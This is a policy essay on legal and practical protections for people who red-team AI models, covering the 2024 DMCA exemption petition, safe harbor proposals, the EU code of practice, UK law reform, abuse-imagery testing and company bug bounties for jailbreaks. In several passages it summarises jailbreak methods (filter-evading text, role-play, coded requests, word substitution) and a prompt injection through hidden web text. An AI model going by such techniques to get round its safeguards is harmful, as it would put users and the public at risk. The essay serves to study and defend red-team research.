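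Specter also writes that researchers still receive legal threats and that the DMCA remains a concern, citing the interviews by Park and Thomas. People petitioning for renewal are bound to stress continuing danger, but the persistence of threats after eleven years of exemptions is striking. The exemption gives a researcher's lawyer a strong reply to a threatening letter, but this helps only if the researcher has a lawyer and hasn't already dropped the project.

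The exemption may also have had a benefit outside copyright law. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to prosecute good-faith security researchers, and it defined such research in nearly the same words as the exemption. Copyright officials had already spent years arguing over what careful research looks like, and prosecutors could adopt the resulting definition.

### The petition for AI research

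In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models, with measures to prevent misuse. The main supporters were the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group for security policy; HackerOne, a bug bounty company; OpenPolicy, a policy firm; and a group of academic researchers. Shayne Longpre, the lead author of the safe harbor paper, was on the panel at the April 2024 hearing, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024).

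The supporters wanted a much broader exemption than Weiss had asked for. It would have covered research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems in general, including whether they discriminate or produce harmful material. The supporters worried that the existing exemption might not protect tests for discrimination, because a court might not regard discrimination as a security flaw.

The supporters named three kinds of barrier that researchers have to get around. AI companies require accounts and can close them. They set rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send. They also build in safeguards against harmful requests, which researchers bypass by, for example, adding text that stops a filter from recognising a forbidden prompt. The supporters said some researchers had declined to do studies for fear of losing their accounts or being sued.

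The opponents included the app makers' trade association ACT, a coalition of copyright owners, and the two organisations that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the exemption was far too broad. Manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so a right to break the locks on anything containing AI might include the locks that protect films. They also called the request premature, because Congress and federal agencies were still deciding how to regulate AI.

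The opponents' best argument was that the researchers had blamed the wrong law. The organisations that license disc locks pointed out that nobody was proposing to break a password, and that the other barriers did not seem to control access to the models. The researchers' obstacle was the companies' terms of use. Steven Englund, who spoke for the copyright owners, told the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

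Supporters of the exemption had to argue that ordinary jailbreaking might break the law, because nobody needs an exemption for something that is already legal. If the Copyright Office had agreed with that argument but refused the exemption for another reason, AI testers would have been worse off than before the request.

NTIA said neither side has much incentive to examine whether a barrier counts as a lock under Section 1201, and urged the Copyright Office to be more assertive about answering that question itself. NTIA supported an AI exemption modelled on the one for security research, but doubted that Section 1201 covered several of the barriers and techniques the exemption's supporters had listed. If it didn't, NTIA wanted the Office to say so explicitly, because the uncertainty itself burdened important research. As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading the existing security exemption to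 cover at least some AI research.

### Why the Register advised against it

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, first narrowed the proposal to fit the evidence. The supporters' wording would have covered every program on a device that ran an AI system, including programs unrelated to AI. They also hadn't given specific examples of Section 1201 obstructing research on systems that don't generate content. Perlmutter therefore considered only generative AI that companies run on their own servers and offer online.

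Within those limits, she agreed with the researchers that their work probably did not infringe copyright. But they failed to show that Section 1201 caused the harm they described. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, that harm came from companies' control over their own closed systems, and the research probably did not involve the kind of conduct that Section 1201 forbids.

Even if Congress had repealed Section 1201 that week, OpenAI could still have closed a tester's account, limited the number of requests and blocked suspicious prompts. Repeal would have changed little for the researcher, so a three-year exemption could not have helped much either.

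This reasoning is convincing for account bans but less so for fear of the law itself. Boucher stopped testing because of Section 1201, whether or not the law applied. But if the law doesn't cover jailbreaking, a clear official statement to that effect should reassure people about as well as an exemption would, at least if they hear about it and trust it.

Perlmutter also had little evidence to work with, because the record contained warnings from experts but few examples of specific studies that Section 1201 had stopped. Researchers who gave up a project out of fear may not want to explain in a public filing which law they thought they would break. A procedure that requires detailed proof of a chilling effect will therefore tend to miss some of the people most affected.

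In the final rule, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), the Librarian followed the recommendation. Perlmutter stressed that denying a petition was not a judgment about the value of the research, and suggested that Congress might want to act. She also invited AI researchers to return in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was harming their work.

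### Why the losing side was pleased

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the outcome as a defeat for the researchers. HackerOne described it as *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasons for the denial good news. The center hosts the Hacking Policy Council, so it had some reason to present the result favorably.

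The council still has a good case. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office had clarified at the council's request that several common research techniques do not violate Section 1201 on their own. These include using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails. They also include something Boucher had been afraid to do, which is opening a new account after the company has closed the first one because of the research.

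The definition of a lock supports this reading. Someone who gets past a safety filter receives new text but no access to the model's code, and rewording a question is very different from decrypting a program. Opponents of the exemption made much the same argument to defeat it, and their success helped establish that copyright law was not the obstacle.

A permanent reading of the law is in some ways better than an exemption, because it doesn't expire after three years and nobody has to meet a test of good faith to benefit from it. Even without that test, criminals who use a jailbreak to attack somebody can be prosecuted for the attack.

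The Register's reading is also weaker than an exemption because a judge could reject it if a company sued a jailbreaker, though the judge would probably take the Copyright Office's view seriously. An exemption is a regulation, and a researcher who met its conditions would have a firm defence against a claim for breaking the lock. The Register's reading concerned common techniques for testing hosted models, so it would not help someone who broke into a company's servers and copied the model itself.

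Felten lost his lawsuit, but the Justice Department had stated in its filings that scientists studying access controls were not breaking the DMCA, and the record industry had disowned its threat. His team decided not to appeal. Other researchers still faced legal threats despite those assurances, so AI testers would be unwise to expect too much from the assurances they have been given.

### What an exemption can't do for AI testers

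Security researchers gained a lot from their exemption because they usually already had the product they wanted to test. If a digital lock is the main thing stopping people from testing a router they own, permission to break the lock lets them test it.

Such permission does much less for a person testing Claude or ChatGPT, because it gives nobody a right to use another company's servers.

An exemption would also not have helped against the June 2026 export order, because the Librarian of Congress cannot suspend export controls. Copyright law does not address a tester's fear that a report will lead to another shutdown, because the shutdown would be imposed on the model rather than on the tester.

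Researchers who use open-weight models often don't need an exemption, because there may be no lock to break.

The case for an AI exemption is strongest for models that companies encrypt and install in products. For example, a researcher who wanted to know whether a household robot treated people differently by race might need to decrypt the model, which runs on the robot without an internet connection, and test it thousands of times. Decrypting it is clearly circumvention if the software is protected by copyright, and the current exemption might not apply, because bias is not obviously a security flaw. The researcher would also own the robot, so the manufacturer couldn't end the study by closing an account. An exemption could therefore determine whether the study happens, as it could for the router.

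The 2024 denial leaves this case open because Perlmutter considered only models offered online. The supporters had concentrated on chatbots and image generators, the systems most people wanted to test but an exemption could do least to open to testing.

For hosted models, the most important promises have to come from the companies. HackerOne later sought them through a voluntary framework for good-faith AI research. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, describes the framework as covering safety problems and other unexpected behaviour as well as security.

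### The next round

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, and petitions were due by 24 August 2026. The exemption for good-faith security research looks likely to be renewed. It appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026), and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption for which the Office received a petition, except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition.

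It is less clear whether anyone has requested an AI exemption again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but the only subjects it mentions relate to repair. Supporters of the proposals have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later.

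If one of the ten petitions concerns AI, its supporters will need better evidence than they had in 2024, preferably examples of studies that researchers abandoned because they would have had to bypass an actual access control. If none does, the earliest a new exemption could come on the ordinary timetable is October 2030. AI companies release new models every few months, and NTIA had already warned that a three-year exemption process struggles to keep up with fast-moving technology.

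## Safe harbor proposals for AI research

Researchers who test a model on a company's servers risk being sued or losing their accounts. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue such researchers (a legal safe harbor) or close their accounts (a technical safe harbor). An open letter that month backed the idea. Companies, regulators and legislators have since produced their own versions, most of which protect far fewer people than the original would have.

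### The legal promise

Longpre and colleagues drafted the legal promise for companies to adopt. The company agrees not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. It gives up claims under the DMCA for getting around technical protections, and treats the research as authorized access under the CFAA, the main US hacking law, and similar state laws. It also waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If somebody else takes the researcher to court, the company will state that the research was in good faith.

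In return, researchers test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. They avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If they come across other people's data, they stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies.

The promise covers any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, so it would protect someone who got a chatbot to give racist advice as well as someone who got it to write malware. It also covers anyone who follows the rules, with or without a university post. Disputes would be decided by how the researcher behaved, and Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not make the final decision. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. That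 discretion allows a company to drop its promise when a finding embarrasses it.

### The technical promise

A promise not to sue doesn't stop an automated system from closing a researcher's account. Under the technical safe harbor, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and doesn't restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. It runs an access programme with independent review, hears appeals, and restores wrongly closed accounts.

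This promise is harder to keep because a company that sees an account asking for malware has to decide quickly whether to let it continue, while a court can take months to decide whether a researcher behaved properly. An honest tester and an attacker may send the same prompts, so the company needs to know something about who sent them.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or public bodies could vouch for researchers. A company would give each partner organisation its own access keys, and the partner would decide who may use them and answer for any misuse. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers, could help choose the first partners. Meta had already used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the go-between. Longpre and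 colleagues acknowledge the risk that a company would pick a few friendly partners and leave out its critics.

A company unwilling to share control over access could instead let outsiders review its suspensions. Researchers would register each project in advance, listing their names, institutions, account key, timetable and the forbidden topics they planned to test. The company could suspend any unregistered account its filters flagged, but if they flagged a registered one, staff would first check whether it belonged to a recognised research institution, whether the prompts matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. Staff who still had doubts could suspend the account but would tell the institution why. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days.

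Most attackers would fail these checks, which require a university department to stand behind the work, but so would many honest testers. Tim Boucher and Reid Southen are artists, and the paper lists Southen as an author without an institution. The researcher known as @log4j was examining their own television. Unlike the legal promise, which depends on what people do, this version of the technical promise depends largely on where they work. A nonprofit that vouched for independent testers could help more of them qualify.

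### What companies have promised

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024.

| Company | Promise to outside researchers, early 2024 | Appeals process for suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | None found |
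| Cohere | Attacks on its models allowed if testers reported harmful results | None found |
| Google | None | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its safe harbor after its staff read a draft of the proposal, though the new wording did not make entirely clear what was covered. Midjourney frequently suspended researchers even though it had an appeals process, so such a process does little to reassure researchers unless someone outside the company has a say in the decisions.

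In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. The clearest progress since then has been in creating channels for reporting AI flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of these, including those of three large developers.

- **Anthropic** takes reports through HackerOne and accepts anonymous ones.
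- **Google** has a programme for AI flaws that covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines. It sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere, and reporters can't be anonymous.
- **OpenAI** has one form for harmful content and another for security flaws, and some problems could go on either. Neither accepts anonymous reports.

A company can thank someone for a report and still close the account they used to produce it, so a reporting form is not a safe harbor. Anthropic's verified access for security professionals isn't one either, because it doesn't cover attacks on Claude's own safeguards.

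### One report for many companies

Some researchers publish a jailbreak on social media because they don't know where else to send it. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to had never heard of the OpenAI and Anthropic reporting channels. Others had found flaws in several companies' models and faced a different form for each company. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while one run by the research organisation MITRE had 53.

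FLARE-AI is a free, open-source reporting tool meant to replace that work with one form. It builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, by accepting reports of every kind of AI flaw, not only security holes. Researchers first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the later questions, only six of which are required. They can download the finished report or have the tool send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases.

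The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads people to report more.

FLARE-AI doesn't require a name, which may reassure people who fear retaliation. But a company that receives a jailbreak prompt in a report could search its logs for the account that used it, so anonymity protects better against public blame than against a ban.

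### HackerOne's model statement

In January 2026, HackerOne published a framework for good-faith AI research that other companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, according to HackerOne (2026). It also agrees to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorized work. These commitments apply only to AI systems that the company owns or controls.

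HackerOne says on its explanatory page, *Safe Harbor*, that a company shouldn't decide by itself that a researcher acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to common practice in security research. The company also can't withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. But HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute in which each side says common practice supports it.

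HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so a company could display the safe harbor badge without opening its main chatbot to testing. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor. The announced commitments don't include keeping a tester's account open.

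### Europe protects the evaluators that companies choose

The European Union has combined the legal and technical promises in one sentence. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, gives them a way to comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

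The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign the code to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models. The evaluators also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to any available record of the model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers may not subject them to "any legal or technical retaliation" for testing the models or publishing their findings.

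Unless they have permission or legal grounds, evaluators lose this protection if they intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, or use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public. They also lose it if they use their findings to threaten anyone or don't follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The code's example is a finding whose publication would materially increase the danger. A developer could say that about almost any new universal jailbreak, so the shorter deadline may apply mostly to findings that matter less.

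Giving evaluators access to the least guarded version of a model would help in disputes about how severe a jailbreak is. They could measure the model's capabilities without first finding a jailbreak, then check how much of that capability a particular jailbreak unlocks.

But the clause protects only the evaluators that a developer selects, not those who never applied or were turned down. The developer has to publish its selection criteria. It does not have to give evaluators this access if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a comparable one. The people who led the drafting expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Developers that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act, but they have not made the code's promise not to retaliate.

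### Changing the law in Britain and the United States

The British government is trying to protect researchers from prosecution, which a company's promise can't do. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and has no defence for research. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised on 3 December 2025 to add one for researchers who met certain safeguards. In February 2026, two opposition MPs proposed clauses to force a review of the act. The MPs withdrew the clauses after ministers gave assurances about the government's plans, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May, the government said the reform would be part of a National Security Bill.

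The details disappointed many researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the proposal, reports that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming it was real. They would also have to do the work personally, be British nationals, and hold an accreditation held by only about 300 people, or 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. When the House of Lords later debated a separate cybersecurity bill, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the National Security Bill as forthcoming.

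A defence this narrow would barely protect people who jailbreak AI models, because jailbreaking isn't scanning. A tester who had to stop at the first sign of a weakness also couldn't check whether the model's dangerous-looking answers were accurate.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) took the original proposal to US federal policymakers. Congress has passed no general protection for people who test AI models. The closest federal equivalent is still the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers, and CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant its own statement to build on that policy.

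### When having the evidence is a crime

A company's promise of safe harbor cannot remove the legal risk of testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. Possessing such images is a crime, and British law treats AI-generated ones the same as real ones. Good intentions may be no defence, so a tester who gets the generator to produce such an image may have committed a crime, and may commit another by attaching the image to a report. The company's own testers face the same risk.

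Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, said in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that red teamers, unlike abusers, work "with one hand tied behind their backs." Developers can remove abuse images from a model's training data, but the model may still produce new ones. They can also check whether a filter blocks a written request without running the generator, but this doesn't show what the generator would produce if the filter missed a request. In its industry guide, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, the Tech Coalition tells testers that law and ethics limit what they can generate directly.

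Only legislators can remove this obstacle, and so far they have done so piecemeal. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing abuse material, but stricter federal law still applies there. A US Senate bill from July 2025 would have the standards agency NIST write a voluntary framework for finding and removing abuse images in training data, and would give developers that followed it some immunity from civil lawsuits. Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress on the bill since John Cornyn introduced it. The bill covers only training data, so it wouldn't protect people who test a model's outputs, and civil immunity wouldn't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

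In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states to create a safe harbor for good-faith work to prevent abuse imagery. It also asks them to clarify when an attempt counts as a crime. This matters because a test prompt can look like an attempt to make an illegal image. Pfefferkorn wants a narrow federal law for developers. After the scandal over sexualised images from xAI's Grok, she called on Congress to hold hearings immediately, according to Newser. She pointed out that the Justice Department protected security researchers only after major Russian hacks.

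The British government has gone further by announcing laws that would let organisations test whether models can produce this material. DIGIT reports that the tests could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of people who haven't consented.

A short list of approved testers makes more sense for jailbreaks that produce harmful images than for other jailbreaks, because every successful test creates such an image and a person who wanted the images could easily claim to be testing. A law can specify who may run the tests, on what equipment, and how soon they must destroy the results. People who discover the problem by accident mainly need to know whom to tell. FLARE-AI directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't take the report itself. Few of the 12 existing reporting systems gave any guidance.

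### Objections to safe harbors

**Attackers could claim good faith.** The British government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. According to The Record, industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is a good answer for lawsuits and prosecutions, because a court can look at what the person did with the findings.

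A safe harbor that protects accounts from suspension is harder to justify, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher and do damage while the company is still checking who they are. But the company can keep the account open and still block dangerous output during that check. A tester who is studying the filters learns something from each block. Longpre and colleagues believe that the benefits of wider testing outweigh the added misuse, but they acknowledge that the question needs more evidence.

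**Under all these designs, companies would still largely decide who counts as a researcher.** The company writes the disclosure policy and can make it so strict that few useful tests qualify. Under the EU code, it also picks the evaluators. Companies have some legitimate reasons to want control, including protecting trade secrets and avoiding the harm a bad choice could do. Letting the company make the first decision and an outsider hear appeals would respect those reasons. If the company also published how many applications and appeals were rejected, outsiders could see whether its critics fared worse than its friends.

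**A company's promise doesn't bind anyone else.** People often use a model through another company's product, as programmers do when they use Claude in the coding tool Cursor, and that company has its own terms. Copyright owners and prosecutors can also ignore the promise. It would still help a researcher in court, because the computer owner's statement that access was authorized would be strong evidence in a CFAA case.

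British researchers say they can't buy insurance or instruct their staff on the basis of informal assurances. The Record reports that one researcher told a senior police officer about having entered a criminal's network during an investigation, and the officer replied that prosecutors would consider the public interest.

**Disclosure can help attackers.** The proposals that cover publication protect only people who follow disclosure rules, so someone who posts a new universal jailbreak the day they find it would usually get no protection. A jailbreak that the developer still hasn't fixed by the disclosure deadline is a harder case. The researcher could then publish how serious it is and how the developer responded but keep the prompt private, which puts pressure on the company without giving attackers the method.

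Sending one report to many recipients is risky because any of them could leak it. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no central store of reports, though its recipients will have copies.

### The Amazon report under each design

The safe harbors would have changed very little about the Fable 5 shutdown.

| Design | Would it have covered Amazon's researchers? | What might have changed |
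|---|---|---|
| Legal promise of 2024 | Yes, unless telling officials broke the confidentiality rule | Little, as Anthropic is not known to have threatened them |
| Technical promise of 2024 | Probably, if they had registered the project | Nothing after the shutdown, which cut off every account |
| FLARE-AI | Yes, as a way to report | Other developers might have seen the finding sooner |
| HackerOne's statement | Only if Anthropic had adopted it for Fable 5 | Little |
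| EU code of practice | Only if Anthropic had selected them as independent evaluators | They could have published after about six weeks |
| British defence, as reported | No | Nothing |

The 2024 proposal requires researchers to keep details confidential for the agreed period, and its summary of their duties includes no exception for telling governments. On a strict reading, Amazon could have lost its protection by warning officials. A safe harbor should let people tell a government about a serious danger at any time, because otherwise a company could punish them for it. But Amazon's warning also led to the shutdown, so this exception would not address researchers' other fear, that reporting a jailbreak will lead to a shutdown.

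Sharing the report with other AI companies might have made the most difference. If Amazon had sent its finding to OpenAI and Google as well, their staff could have tried the same code on their own models. Officials might then have had a comparison like Anthropic's before they acted. But these rivals might well have kept quiet about having the same weakness while the government was looking for someone to restrict.

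### Limiting what a government can do with a report

A rule that addressed the shutdown would have to bind officials. It could forbid them to restrict a model solely because of a good-faith report. Before acting, they would need their own evidence, such as a test that reproduced the finding and a comparison with other available models.

Researchers would have some assurance that their reports would be tested before any ban, and they would be easier to defend if a ban followed. Developers would have less reason to treat outside testers as a threat to their business. The public would be less likely to lose a useful model over a finding that proved trivial.

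This rule would delay the response to a real emergency. If a researcher sent officials a complete and accurate method for making a biological weapon, the officials would have to repeat the work while the model stayed online. If the rule protected only good-faith reports, officials could act at once on a tip from a criminal but would have to wait if a careful researcher sent the same tip. Developers would learn to describe every damaging report as good-faith research, and researchers who wanted the government to step in would find that their reports carried less weight.

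Under US aviation law, pilots can report safety problems to a programme that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator may not use those reports to punish them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The regulator can still act on a dangerous fault in an aircraft. An equivalent for AI would bar officials from using a jailbreak report against the researcher who sent it, but still let them act on the problem with the model.

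For the model itself, it would be better to require officials to get confirmation of every jailbreak report, whoever sent it, and to let them impose a restriction for a few days while they do. They would also have to keep a record of their tests for a court or an independent expert to examine. Otherwise the requirement would be easy to evade, because an official could cite an internal evaluation without showing any results, as Jeffrey Kessler appears to have done when he defended the Fable 5 order.

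## Bug bounties and disclosure policies at AI companies

Someone who finds a jailbreak today has to report it through whatever programme the company already runs. This may be a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope, or a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for reporting and may offer no money. Most of these programmes grew out of ordinary software security. Many exclude jailbreaks, and the two that pay for them also have the strictest secrecy rules.

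### One report from start to finish

Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026, cover every stage of a report. A researcher might find, for example, that hidden text on a web page makes Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, leak another user's private data, and that a cleverly worded prompt makes it explain how to write malware.

The researcher must be at least 14, can't live in a country under US sanctions, and can't have worked for Microsoft in the past six months. Government and public education employees need permission, and any money goes to their employer. Microsoft also asks testers to include "MSOBB" in their account name where possible, to identify it as a research account.

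A report must also be in scope to earn a bounty. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000, and the data leak could earn up to $12,000 as a critical case of information disclosure. The malware prompt would probably earn nothing, because Microsoft excludes "content-related issues" from the bounty. The researcher can still report it through the same portal under the category "AI derived harm".

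Microsoft's engineers then try to reproduce the problem and judge its severity, which typically takes two weeks. Normally, only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. A researcher who thinks Microsoft has graded the flaw too low can ask for one new review within 30 days, and that decision is final.

Microsoft may pay a bounty before it fixes the vulnerability. Until it announces the fix, the researcher must keep the submission confidential, even from the reviewers of an academic conference. After the announcement, the researcher may describe the submission in general terms but must wait 30 days before publishing working attack code. Microsoft sets itself no deadline, and a researcher who tries to impose one forfeits the bounty.

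Microsoft promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for good-faith research that follows its rules, and it waives site policies that would forbid the research. Microsoft alone decides what counts as good faith. A researcher with a claim against Microsoft over the programme can recover at most $100.

Under these rules, permission to publish depends on a fix. That works reasonably well for the data leak, because Microsoft can repair it and say so, but badly for the malware prompt, which Microsoft may never regard as something to fix.

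### What six companies accept

Google draws a similar line. It launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems are out of scope. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the top payment at $30,000 and says Google had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. Meta pays for privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, pays for ordinary security flaws and gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks.

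OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks, but only universal ones in a few dangerous subjects. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a temporary bounty for biology jailbreaks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Programme and date of terms | Jailbreaks in scope? | Do narrow ones count? | Top payment | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks (May 2025) | Yes, on weapons of mass destruction | No | $25,000 | By invitation, after applying |
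| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks (August 2026) | Yes, in Fable 5 | Apparently | None | Open |
| OpenAI, biology (July 2026) | Yes, universal ones | Partial successes, at OpenAI's discretion | $50,000 | By application |
| Google, AI flaws (October 2025) | No | No | $20,000 or $30,000 in press reports, for other flaws | Open |
| Microsoft, Copilot (April and November 2026) | No | No | $30,000, for other flaws | Open |
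| Meta (undated, in use in 2026) | No | No | $300,000, for other flaws | Mostly open |
| xAI (valid until June 2026) | No, email only | No | $20,000, for other flaws | Open |

The next table covers the same programmes. "Not stated" marks points that the published descriptions don't address.

| Programme | Confidentiality | Promise not to sue | Protection of accounts | When the finder may publish |
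|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, universal | Applies even after a fix | Not stated | Not stated | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber | No non-disclosure agreement | Not stated | Not stated | After agreeing a time with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology | Non-disclosure agreement covers everything | Not stated | Not stated | No date given |
| Google | Not stated | None found in early 2024 | None found in early 2024 | Not stated |
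| Microsoft | Until the fix | Yes, for research within the rules | Waives conflicting site policies | After the fix, with attack code 30 days later |
| Meta | Until Meta has had time to respond | Yes, at Meta's sole discretion | Waives conflicting terms | After a "reasonable time" |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Microsoft and Meta have the clearest written protections, but a jailbreaker can't rely on them. Meta authorises security testing of products within its scope, and a prompt that produces a dangerous answer may not qualify. Both companies waive conflicting rules, but neither promises outright to keep a tester's account open.

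A jailbreaker who can't get into a paid programme may have trouble reaching anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, but had no space to explain a method, got no acknowledgement and couldn't track a report. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that Grok had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

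Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to contact people they knew inside a company to get its attention, which Meta tells bounty hunters not to do. The two also suspect that some companies prefer not to reply because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues for negligence. That would be a strong incentive, but a small team with a full inbox might also leave an email unanswered.

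OpenAI's second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, is open to the public. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in March, the programme excluded jailbreaks but covered attacks that hijack someone else's AI agent, if they succeed at least half the time. It may also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear, separate fix. Many jailbreaks would not qualify, however serious the harm, because they have no such fix.

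Researchers can also sell a jailbreak to someone other than the developer. The *Program Scope* of 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights.

### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic started one that month, an invitation-only program through HackerOne that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

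A bounty needs a way to distinguish universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, and Anthropic uses a fixed list of harmful questions. In an early round with 183 active participants, it counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten questions on the list in detail.

The best-documented round was a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants tried to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Anthropic's new classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chat messages from 339 participants. Four teams passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, one with a nearly universal jailbreak, and two with multiple jailbreaks.

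The four teams shared $55,000, although Anthropic had advertised only two prizes totalling $30,000. The payout averaged about $160 per participant, but most received nothing. Successful methods included writing requests in code, role-play, and replacing harmful words with harmless ones. Anthropic learned which of its defences to re-examine, and the prizes totalled well below one engineer's annual salary.

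In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released, then moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or forums. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers and listed Anthropic as the only one with a paid bounty for universal jailbreaks.

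Before Fable 5 came out in June 2026, outside testers in another bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Insurance Journal (2026). If testers find a universal jailbreak once every *h* hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is roughly *e*^(−1000/*h*). That chance is 5% if *h* is 330 hours, so the result is good evidence that the average is longer than that. The chance is 37% if *h* is 1,000 hours, so the result can't rule out an average of 1,000 hours, which ten people working full time would put in over two and a half weeks. The calculation assumes that attackers are no more skilled than the bounty hunters.

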